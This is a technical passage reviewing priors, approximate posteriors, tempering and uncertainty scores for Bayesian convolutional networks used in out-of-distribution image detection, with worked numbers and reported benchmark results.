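A single value of $\sigma_p$ has to suit both the many weights near zero and the few large ones. With $\sigma_p = 0.1$, the penalty on a weight of 0.5 is 12.5 nats. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the penalty is only 0.5 nats, but every redundant weight then tends towards a standard deviation of 0.5 and adds noise to the network. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found that network weights after ordinary training have heavier tails than a Gaussian, though less so in deeper layers. Priors based on these patterns improved classification.

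### A mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian

The scale mixture of Blundell and colleagues has heavier tails. It combines two zero-mean Gaussians:

$$p(w) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(w; 0, \sigma_1^2) + (1 - \pi)\,\mathcal{N}(w; 0, \sigma_2^2)$$

This mixture of two Gaussians lowered their error on digits. It adds no parameters to the network, but the user has to choose three numbers instead of one. Raina and Schmah set $\pi = 0.75$, $\sigma_1 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.5$. They use the weighted average of the divergences from the two Gaussians as an upper bound on the divergence from the mixture.

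Unfortunately, this bound cancels the benefit of the mixture. Written out for one weight, it is

$$-\log\sigma + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2}\left(\frac{\pi}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1-\pi}{\sigma_2^2}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the divergence from a single Gaussian. With Raina and Schmah's numbers the bracket equals $75 + 1 = 76$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.115. Constants do not affect gradients, so training with the bound is identical to training with a plain Gaussian prior of that width. The difference from a true mixture is large for large weights, as the gradient towards zero shows for a weight with negligible spread:

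| Weight | Gaussian, $\sigma_p = 0.1$ | True scale mixture | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.0 | 38 |

### A prior centred on pretrained weights

*Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo, 2019) introduces MOPED, a method that derives the prior from an ordinary network of the same design. The user trains the ordinary network first, which gives a value $w_0$ for each weight. The prior for that weight is a Gaussian with mean $w_0$ and standard deviation 1. Variational training starts with the approximate posterior's mean at $\mu = w_0$ and its standard deviation at $\sigma = \delta|w_0|$, where $\delta$ is a small fraction that the user chooses.

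Krishnan and colleagues compared the accuracy of ordinary networks with that of mean-field networks trained with and without MOPED:

| Network and data | Ordinary | Mean-field, random start | Mean-field, MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-101 C3D, video clips | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |

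The method makes little difference for a small network on digits, but it determines whether the largest network in the table succeeds or fails.

MOPED changes both the prior and the starting point, and the starting point probably accounts for most of its effect. A prior with standard deviation 1 is so wide that its centre matters little. Moving the centre from zero to 0.05 lowers the KL term for a weight with mean 0.05 by only 0.00125 nats. Over the roughly 860,000 weights of the ResNet-56, the total reduction is about 1,100 nats, compared with a loss of 115,000 nats from guessing on CIFAR-10.

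Setting the prior means to pretrained weights requires an additional training run, unless a pretrained network already exists, and one more stored number per weight. It is also objectionable in principle if both stages use the same images, because those images then count twice. Pretraining on a different dataset avoids this problem.

### Whether a plain Gaussian prior weakens mutual information

Raina and Schmah suggest that the prior also affects which detection score works. In their experiment with 5,000 digits and the scale mixture, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 95.3% for mutual information and 95.6% for predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, where they used MOPED, mutual information averaged 68.7% and predictive entropy 91.2%. They attribute the drop in mutual information's AUROC to the simpler Gaussian prior and recommend flexible,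 multimodal priors.

These two experiments do not isolate the effect of the prior, because they also differ in dataset, architecture (LeNet-5 and ResNet18) and pretraining (only the ResNet18 started from ImageNet weights). The priors are also more alike than they appear. A mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero has a single peak, so it isn't multimodal, and with the upper bound it acts as a plain Gaussian.

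The starting spreads are another possible cause. Raina and Schmah set $\delta = 0.01$, so a weight of 0.05 starts with a spread of 0.0005. They held back 1,000 of their 5,000 images for validation and trained on the other 4,000 for 200 epochs in batches of 32, which makes 25,000 updates. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam can move $\rho$ by about 2.5 over those updates, even if every gradient points the same way. The spread could then grow at most about twelvefold, to 0.006, which is still far below the prior's standard deviation of 1. Weight samples this close together are small variations on one network, so their disagreement may reflect how sensitive that network is to small changes rather than uncertainty about which solution is right.

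A fair test would train the same LeNet-5 with each prior and estimate the mixture's divergence by sampling.

### An independent Gaussian for each weight

The mean-field Gaussian doubles the number of learned parameters and ignores all correlations between weights. It can also be hard to train at scale. In *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019) trained networks of about 15 million parameters to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The plain mean-field network diagnosed the disease with an AUROC of 63.6%, which rose to 93.9% after ad-hoc adjustments to the training. An epoch took 16.0 minutes, compared with 5.6 minutes for a dropout network with the same number of parameters.

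Farquhar and colleagues attribute unstable training to the geometry of Gaussians in high dimensions. If a layer has $D$ weights, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical sample lies about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean. For a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out, which has 36,864 weights, that distance is about $192\sigma$. Nearly all the probability is in a thin shell, which they call a soap bubble, at about this distance from the mean. When $\sigma$ is large, different samples are therefore far apart and give very different gradients, which makes training unstable.

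Their radial posterior replaces the distance with a single random number per layer:

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}\, r$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the usual vector of Gaussian noise. Dividing it by its length leaves only a random direction, and $r$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\sigma$ is the same for every weight in a layer, a typical sample lies within about $\sigma$ of the mean, whatever the size of the layer. This posterior has as many parameters as the mean-field Gaussian, and an epoch took 16.2 minutes. The AUROC for the diagnosis was 94.3%, slightly higher than that of the adjusted mean-field network, and was reached without those adjustments.

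Each weight now varies by only $\sigma/\sqrt{D}$, so in the example layer a $\sigma$ of 0.1 moves a typical weight by about 0.0005. This matters for OOD detection because weight samples will disagree much less than mean-field samples unless training raises $\sigma$. The divergence term allows this increase, since it favours a $\sigma$ of about $\sigma_p\sqrt{D}$ for redundant weights, but the two methods are unlikely to produce similar disagreement when started from the same $\rho$.

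### Dropout as variational inference

Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at every step. It is normally switched off at test time. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) use Monte Carlo dropout, which means they leave dropout on at test time, run the network several times on the same image, and average the predictions.

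They interpret it as variational inference as follows. Dropout multiplies each input unit $j$ of a layer by a number $z_j$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting all the weights attached to it to zero, so each pattern of dropped units defines a weight sample:

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

Suppose a layer has one output and two inputs with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and $p = 0.5$. The four equally likely samples are then (0.5, −0.3), (0.5, 0), (0, −0.3) and (0, 0). The approximate posterior is the distribution of these samples, and its only learned parameters are the weights $M$. In the ELBO, the data term gives the ordinary classification loss with dropout on, and the divergence gives approximately weight decay, so ordinary dropout training with weight decay maximises an approximate ELBO.

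This approach needs no extra parameters, and Gal and Ghahramani report the same training time as for a standard network. It also made dropout useful after convolutional layers, where averaging random passes at test time worked but the standard method, a single pass with rescaled weights, performed poorly.

One objection to treating Monte Carlo dropout as variational inference is that its sampled weights take only a finite number of values, so the exact divergence of their distribution from a Gaussian prior is infinite. The match with weight decay therefore depends on an approximation. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, do not count Monte Carlo dropout among the methods that optimise the variational objective directly.

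Farquhar and colleagues object that an approximate posterior restricted to a finite set of values gives almost all possible weights a probability of exactly zero, which they consider implausibly overconfident. This matters most when the posterior will serve as the prior for a later task, because no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. It matters less for OOD detection, which only needs weight samples whose predictions disagree more on OOD images than on in-distribution ones.

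A more practical problem is that the spread is set by hand. The standard deviation of a weight divided by its mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 for $p = 0.5$ and a third for $p = 0.9$. If $p$ is fixed, this ratio stays the same even with ten times as many training images, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. Training can still adjust $M$ so that the predictions vary less, but it cannot give different weights different relative spreads.

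Gal and Ghahramani's convolutional version of dropout also drops units separately at each position in the image, so it has the same weakness as the two-convolution layer. Dropping whole channels would avoid this weakness.

### Only the last layer

An option that takes less computation is an ordinary network with a distribution over only the last layer's weights. In LeNet-5, those are 840 of the 61,470 weights, so the distribution adds a negligible number of parameters. The user can fit it by variational inference or, after ordinary training, by the Laplace method, which centers a Gaussian at the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there.

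In last-layer inference, the earlier layers are the same in every sample. If they give an unfamiliar image features that resemble those of a familiar one, the samples will agree on it as much as they would on the familiar image. In Shen and colleagues' test with house numbers, a last-layer Laplace method had an AUROC 0.2 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Last-layer inference suits a user who cannot retrain a large network, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty that a Bayesian CNN is meant to represent.

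### Spreads from the curvature of the loss

Bayes by Backprop learns each spread by gradient descent, which can be slow when the spread starts small. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than $\mu$ and $\rho$. For a Gaussian posterior, the resulting algorithm resembles Adam. It keeps a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss per image and computes each weight's spread directly from $h$. A weight with high curvature gets a small spread because changing it would damage the predictions.

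VOGN (variational online Gauss–Newton) estimates the curvature from the squared gradient of each image. According to Shen and colleagues, Osawa and colleagues obtained promising results with it on ImageNet in 2019, but standard software computes only the average gradient of a batch, so computing and storing a gradient for each image takes extra time and memory. Training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 took 0.68 hours with VOGN and 0.38 hours with ordinary gradient descent.

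IVON (improved variational online Newton), which Shen and colleagues introduced, needs only the average gradient. One step is:

1. Draw $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ and compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss on a batch at $w$.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(w - \mu)/\sigma^2$.
3. Update the running averages of the gradient and the curvature:

$$g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$$

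$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta_2)^2\,\frac{(h-\hat h)^2}{h+\delta}$$

4. Update the mean and the spread, where $t$ is the number of the step:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\frac{g/(1-\beta_1^t) + \delta\mu}{h+\delta}, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is normally the number of training images, and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior and is unrelated to MOPED's $\delta$. The last term in the update of $h$ keeps the variance positive even when an individual estimate $\hat h$ is negative.

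The estimate in step 2 works because the gradient near a minimum is proportional to the distance from it. Suppose the curvature is 2, the mean is at the minimum, and $\sigma = 0.01$. A sample 0.01 above the mean has gradient 0.02, which gives $\hat h = 0.02 \times 0.01/0.0001 = 2$. A sample 0.02 above the mean gives 8, and a sample at the mean gives 0, but the average over many draws is 2. Because single estimates are noisy, $\beta_2$ has to be very close to 1, and Shen and colleagues used 0.99999 on CIFAR-10.

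A ResNet-20 trained with IVON was 92.7% accurate, compared with 91.1% for Bayes by Backprop and 91.9% for ordinary gradient descent. It took 0.38 hours to train, the same as an ordinary network. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON reached 77.5%, about one percentage point better than with ordinary training. IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, a standard component of many image networks, so the ResNet-50 used a different kind of normalisation.

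The starting value of $h$ also needs care, because it sets the initial spread. Shen and colleagues varied it for the ResNet-20. With their settings of $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.0002$, the corresponding spreads are:

| Starting $h$ | Starting spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.7% |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.3% |

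With the widest initial spread, the network stays at chance accuracy. The best initial spread is close to the 0.0067 of the LeNet-5 recipe and has the same drawback. At 1,000 batches per epoch, training for 200 epochs takes 200,000 updates, and the running average of the curvature, $h$, still contains $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, of its starting value at the end. A redundant weight with zero curvature would therefore finish with $h \approx 0.07$ and a spread of about 0.017, although the formula gives 0.32 for $h = 0$. IVON makes variational training fast and accurate, but it can still leave the posterior much too narrow for redundant weights.

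IVON is still used. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) applies it to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input, rather than to image classification.

The times below in minutes are for Farquhar and colleagues' retina networks, and those in hours are for Shen and colleagues' ResNet-20, so only times in the same unit are comparable.

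| Approximate posterior | Learned values per weight | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 2 | 16.0 minutes per epoch |
| Radial | 2 | 16.2 minutes per epoch |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 5.6 minutes per epoch |
| Last layer only | 1, plus 1 for each last-layer weight | About the same as ordinary training |
| VOGN | 2 | 0.68 hours in total |
| IVON | 2 | 0.38 hours in total |

### Cold posteriors

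With any prior and posterior, the user also has to choose the factor $\beta$ that multiplies the divergence, which was 0.1 in the LeNet-5 recipe. Setting $\beta$ below 1 is called tempering. Multiplying the divergence by $\beta$ is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the network trains as if each image appeared ten times in the dataset.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, showed that this is more than a convenience. They drew weights by a simulated random motion that visits settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, rather than by variational inference. They raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. A posterior with $T$ below 1 is called cold. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the exact posterior at $T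 = 1$ predicted worse than a single ordinary network. Accuracy improved markedly below $T = 1/10$, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the averaged predictions were better than the ordinary network's.

They also collected the tempering factors used in papers on variational inference, which ranged from 1/2 down to 0.00001. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well without tempering.

To test whether poor sampling explained the advantage of temperatures below 1, Wenzel and colleagues built small artificial problems in which $T = 1$ must be best. Their sampler performed best at $T = 1$ on these problems and agreed with a more exact method. Changing the width of the Gaussian prior did not remove the advantage, since the best temperature was well below 1 at every width they tried. In fully connected networks, the advantage increased with network size.

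Later work offers several explanations:

- **Data augmentation.** Training usually includes flipped and shifted copies of each image. These contain some additional evidence, but nobody knows how much, so counting each image once may be too little. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that the effect disappears when augmentation is turned off.
- **Curation.** If a dataset contains only images whose labels were clear, the labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this accounts for only part of the effect.
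- **The prior.** *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors alone, so augmentation cannot be the only cause.
- **Underfitting.** *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior can only help if the untempered one underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should.

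Underfitting is the problem, and the other three are possible causes. Mean-field networks can also underfit because the total divergence is large compared with the loss on the labels, so a factor of 1 may not work even with augmentation turned off.

### What tempering does to disagreement

The evidence for cold posteriors is about prediction on familiar inputs. OOD detection depends on the spread between samples, and tempering reduces it. How much depends on the weight and on whether the temperature applies to the prior as well. Take a prior with standard deviation 0.1 and compare a weight that the data constrain, with a curvature of 2,200 in the total loss, with a redundant weight:

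| Factor $\beta$ or temperature $T$ | Constrained weight | Redundant weight, likelihood tempered | Redundant weight, prior tempered too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.1 | 0.0032 |

Redundant weights still reach the full width of the prior when the factor on the divergence is reduced, provided that training runs long enough. IVON behaves like the last column. With $\delta$ and the curvature fixed, multiplying $\lambda$ by ten makes every spread about three times smaller, and Shen and colleagues warn that too large a $\lambda$ can collapse the posterior.

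When the spreads of the weights are small, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the logits. If all spreads shrink by a factor of three, mutual information falls about ninefold on every image. The detection threshold then has to change, but the ranking of the images and the AUROC stay about the same. The ranking changes when the spreads of some weights shrink more than others, and this could improve detection. For example, a filter might respond to a texture that never occurs in the training images. The labels do not constrain the weights that carry its output forward, so the spreads of these weights stay wide while the others narrow, and the sampled networks disagree mainly on images with that texture.

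None of this happens if the spreads stay at their narrow starting values. Anyone who tempers for accuracy should therefore train with two or three values of the tempering factor and compare both disagreement and accuracy.

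## Turning weight samples into a detection score

A trained Bayesian CNN provides a distribution over weights, but a detector needs a single number for each image. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ weight samples from the approximate posterior.
2. Run the image through each of the $M$ networks. Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that network $m$ assigns to class $k$.
3. Average the probabilities, $\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}$.
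4. Compute a score from the average, from the individual predictions, or from both.

Each weight sample should be a complete network, with every filter drawn once and used across the whole image, because separate noise at each position can hide disagreement between samples.

### Predictive entropy and its two parts

The entropy of a list of probabilities, in nats, is $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$ (2.30 for ten classes), when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

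Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H[\bar p]$. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual networks, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]$. Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual predictions from their mean:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

Splitting the logarithm shows how the three quantities are related:

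$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k}\log p_{m,k} \;-\; \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}\Big)\log \bar p_k$$

The first part is minus the expected entropy. The bracket in the second part equals $\bar p_k$, so the second part, with its minus sign, is the predictive entropy. Therefore

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

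Mutual information is an average divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if all $M$ networks give exactly the same probabilities. It is also never larger than predictive entropy.

Mutual information also measures how much, on average, the posterior would change if someone labelled the image and added it to the training data. Raina uses this interpretation to motivate it as an OOD score. If all sampled networks predict the same probabilities for the image, each label has the same likelihood under all of them, so the posterior would not change.

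### Three inputs in numbers

Two classes are enough to show what the scores respond to:

| Predictions of the weight samples | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| All 99/1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first row corresponds to the blurred digit and the second to the shoe. Predictive entropy is the same for both, so only mutual information distinguishes them.

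A clear, familiar image normally produces predictions like those in the last row. If an OOD image produces the same predictions, both scores are just as low, and the detector misses it. No other score based on these probabilities could distinguish the two images.

### Entropy or mutual information

Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, advise against using predictive entropy as an OOD score because ambiguous in-distribution images can score as high as OOD ones. They argue that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because their makers selected images with clear labels. To expose it, they introduced Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with ambiguous ones.

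Mukhoti and colleagues made the ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. They encoded two MNIST digits and decoded a blend of the two codes to get an image somewhere between them. An ensemble of digit classifiers then supplied several plausible labels for each image. The final dataset has 120,000 training and 20,000 test images, half of them ambiguous.

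One step in this procedure favours mutual information. To remove meaningless images, Mukhoti and colleagues filtered out blends with high mutual information, which left ambiguous images on which the ensemble's networks made similar predictions. They trained new networks for their experiments, but those networks probably also make similar predictions on these images. Ambiguous images in real use have not been filtered this way, and some probably have high mutual information as well as high entropy. Dirty-MNIST therefore shows that entropy can fail, but it may exaggerate the advantage of mutual information.

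On curated data, predictive entropy often does better. Mukhoti and colleagues computed both scores for ensembles of ordinary networks, to which the same decomposition applies. They used five Wide-ResNets for CIFAR-10 and three ResNet-50s for ImageNet:

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.7% | 97.2% |
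| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 51.2% | 55.5% |

The differences on CIFAR-10 are small, and neither score is better in every comparison. Mutual information has a clearer lead on ImageNet-O, but both scores are close to chance there.

Mukhoti and colleagues explain why predictive entropy works well by splitting it into expected entropy and mutual information. If familiar images all have low expected entropy, then any image with high predictive entropy is suspicious, whichever part the entropy comes from. Suppose every weight sample assigns an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes. The image can be detected by its predictive entropy of 0.67, which is far above the 0.06 of a clear image, but not by its mutual information, which is 0.

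In an extreme case from Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment, predictive entropy detected photographs of textures with an AUROC of 96.9%, while mutual information reached only 56.4%. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and expected entropy, so most of the separation must have come from expected entropy. The sampled networks individually gave uncertain predictions for the textures, and those predictions were similar across networks, perhaps because the weight samples were too close together to produce different ones.

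Mutual information can also do better than predictive entropy. When Raina and Schmah trained a network on only 500 digits, mutual information detected Japanese characters with an AUROC of 86.1%, compared with 75.3% for entropy. The network misclassified about 7% of test digits, so its predictions were presumably uncertain for many familiar images too, which would raise the entropy of those images. On handwritten characters from other alphabets, entropy did better with the same network, at 99.1% compared with 93.9% for mutual information.

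Active learning experiments also support using mutual information. In active learning, a program repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next, and an ambiguous image is a poor choice because its label teaches the network little. With clean MNIST digits, an ensemble of three networks needed 155 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy when Mukhoti and colleagues chose images by mutual information, and 185 when they chose by predictive entropy. With 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, mutual information did much better than the entropy of a single ordinary network, which never got accuracy above about 50%. Active learning is a different task from OOD detection, but both require a score that stays low for ambiguous images.

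Researchers also disagree about whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty at all. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identify several incoherencies in using it this way. With two classes, mutual information is oddly low, only 0.19 nats, when the weight samples' probabilities for one class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a natural picture of complete ignorance, but it is close to 0.69 nats when half the samples strongly favour one class and half the other.

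Most researchers have kept to predictive entropy or confidence. Only two of the ten papers that Mukhoti and colleagues reviewed examined mutual information, and *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) still uses predictive entropy. The choice between entropy and mutual information should depend on how common ambiguous images are in the in-distribution data, which the user can check by inspecting the validation images with the highest predictive entropy. If most of these are ambiguous, entropy will cause false alarms on similar images in use. If few are, entropy is usually the safer choice because, unlike mutual information, it also detects images on which the sampled networks make similarly uncertain predictions.

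Either score works only if the network is reasonably well trained. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) compares the predictive entropies of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images with those of house-number images, using a ResNet-20 trained by Bayes by Backprop. When the training parameter $\tau$ was small, the network was confident about CIFAR-10 images, and its entropies for house numbers varied widely. When $\tau$ was too large, the approximate posterior stayed at the prior and entropy was high for both datasets, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

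### Disagreement between logits

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits and compresses large leads into probabilities close to 1, which may remove information that would help a detector. Raina therefore measures disagreement between the logits themselves, as follows:

1. Find the predicted class from the averaged probabilities.
2. Take the logit $z_m$ of that class from each weight sample. Replace any value that is not positive with a tiny positive number.
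3. Divide each logit by their sum, $\eta_m = z_m / \sum_j z_j$.
4. Compute the disagreement score, $D = 1/\sum_m \eta_m^2$.

Despite its name, $D$ is high when the samples agree. It equals $M$ if all the logits are the same and approaches 1 if one of them dwarfs the others, so the detector flags images with a low $D$. Four weight samples might give:

| Logits of the predicted class | Mean | $D$ |
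|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 4.00 |
| 8, 10, 10, 12 | 10 | 3.92 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 2.88 |

This score can detect some images that mutual information misses. Suppose three weight samples give two classes the logits (5, 0.4), (9, 4.4) and (2, −2.6). The first logit is 4.6 higher than the second in every sample, so all three samples predict class probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the mutual information is 0. But the predicted class's logit varies across the samples, from 5 to 9 to 2, which lowers $D$ to 2.33 from its maximum of 3.

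A little algebra gives a simpler form of the score. If the logits have mean $\bar z$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$D = \frac{M}{1 + s^2/\bar z^2}$$

So $D$ depends on the spread of the logits relative to their mean. Raina also tested the entropy of the $\eta_m$ and the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits. When the relative spread is small, both depend on the same ratio $s/\bar z$, which explains why all three scores gave nearly identical results.

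Under this formula, $D$ depends on both how much the samples disagree and how large the logits are. With a standard deviation of 1, $D$ is 1% below its maximum when the mean is 10 and 20% below when the mean is 2. Low logits are themselves an OOD signal, and an ordinary network can provide them, so it is misleading to treat $D$ as a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty, as Raina does.

Raina tested the scores on the Bayesian LeNet-5 trained on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 ResNet34 whose last-layer spreads he had multiplied by 100. He drew 500 weight samples and used 5,000 in-distribution images and 5,000 from each OOD dataset. The miss rates below are for a threshold that flags 5% of in-distribution images.

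| Trained on | OOD images | AUROC: mutual information | AUROC: entropy | AUROC: $D$ | Miss rate: mutual information | Miss rate: entropy | Miss rate: $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 28.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| MNIST | Other alphabets | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 18.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
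| MNIST | Printed letters | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.8% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 33.6% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 53.5% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 93.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 41.9% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 93.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 43.8% | 37.1% | 34.0% |

Mutual information has the highest miss rate on every dataset except the Japanese characters. Raina attributes this to the long tail of the mutual information distribution. If a few familiar images have very high mutual information, the threshold has to be high to keep false alarms at 5%, so more OOD images fall below it.

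How predictive entropy and $D$ compare depends on the training data. On MNIST, both miss 11% of OOD images on average. On CIFAR-10, $D$ misses 30% and entropy 37%, although their average AUROCs are almost equal, at 94.2% and 94.1%. The AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones with false-alarm rates that no user would accept, so two scores with similar AUROCs can have miss rates this far apart. With 5,000 OOD images, a miss rate of about 22% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the gap on printed letters is within sampling error. The gaps on CIFAR-10 are too large to be sampling error for this network, but another training run might give different ones.

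The widened last layer makes the CIFAR-10 results harder to interpret. Both a logit and the noise this layer adds to it grow with the length of the feature vector, so the ratio $s/\bar z$ depends mainly on the vector's direction, which an ordinary network also provides. Raina compared his scores only with mutual information and predictive entropy, so it's unclear how much the Bayesian part contributed.

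His experiments also do not settle the dispute over ambiguous images. He cites Dirty-MNIST as a reason to avoid entropy, but all his in-distribution images came from the ordinary, curated datasets.

### Scores from averaged logits

Raina and Schmah average the logits over the $M$ weight samples to get the expected logit vector, $\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m z(x; w_m)$, and compute a score from it. This vector reflects disagreement between the samples only indirectly. If half the samples give two classes the logits (4.6, 0) and the other half give them (0, 4.6), the average is (2.3, 2.3). The disagreement lowers the largest logit from 4.6 in each sample to 2.3 in the average.

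They tested three scores based on this vector:

- The maximum expected logit is the largest entry of $\hat z(x)$. The detector flags images for which it is low.
- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $\hat z(x)$ to the expected logits of the $k$-th nearest training image, with $k = 5$ for MNIST and $k = 10$ for CIFAR-10. A large distance suggests an OOD image.
- The class-conditional score, kNN+, starts with that distance, adds the distance to the closest class, and subtracts the average distance to the other classes.

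The subtraction in kNN+ raises the score of ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. A clear digit at distance 2 from its own class and 12 from the others scores $2 + 2 - 12 = -8$. A digit between two classes might score $3 + 3 - 9 = -3$, and an unfamiliar image far from every class might score $7 + 7 - 10 = 4$. Like predictive entropy, the score therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and it would presumably have the same weakness on ambiguous data.

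With 5,000 training digits, the average AUROC over the four OOD datasets was 96.4% for both kNN+ and the maximum expected logit, compared with 95.6% for predictive entropy. On CIFAR-10, the maximum expected logit averaged 92.6%, predictive entropy 91.2% and kNN+ 90.9%. The maximum expected logit, the simplest of the three scores, did about as well as the others or better, and unlike the nearest-neighbour methods it does not require storing anything about the training images. Raina and Schmah also computed these scores for ordinary networks, which mostly did worse.

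### Scores from earlier layers

The outputs of every layer vary between weight samples, not just the logits and probabilities at the end of the network. *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses this variation in networks with Monte Carlo dropout. The method runs the image through the network 32 times and treats a layer's output from each run as a vector. The layer's score is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between any two of these vectors.

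An earlier method used Euclidean distance, and Nguyen and colleagues show why this can fail. After ten epochs of training on MNIST, the last-layer outputs of their LeNet-5 were less spread out for printed letters than for digits, the opposite of what detection requires. Euclidean distance depends on the length of the vectors as well as the angle between them, and unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter vectors because they activate fewer of the features the network has learned.

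Suppose two vectors for a digit each have length 10 and are 20° apart, while two vectors for a letter each have length 3 and are 60° apart. The Euclidean distance is 3.5 for the digit and 3.0 for the letter, which makes the digit seem more uncertain. The cosine distance is 0.06 for the digit and 0.50 for the letter, which correctly ranks the letter as more uncertain.

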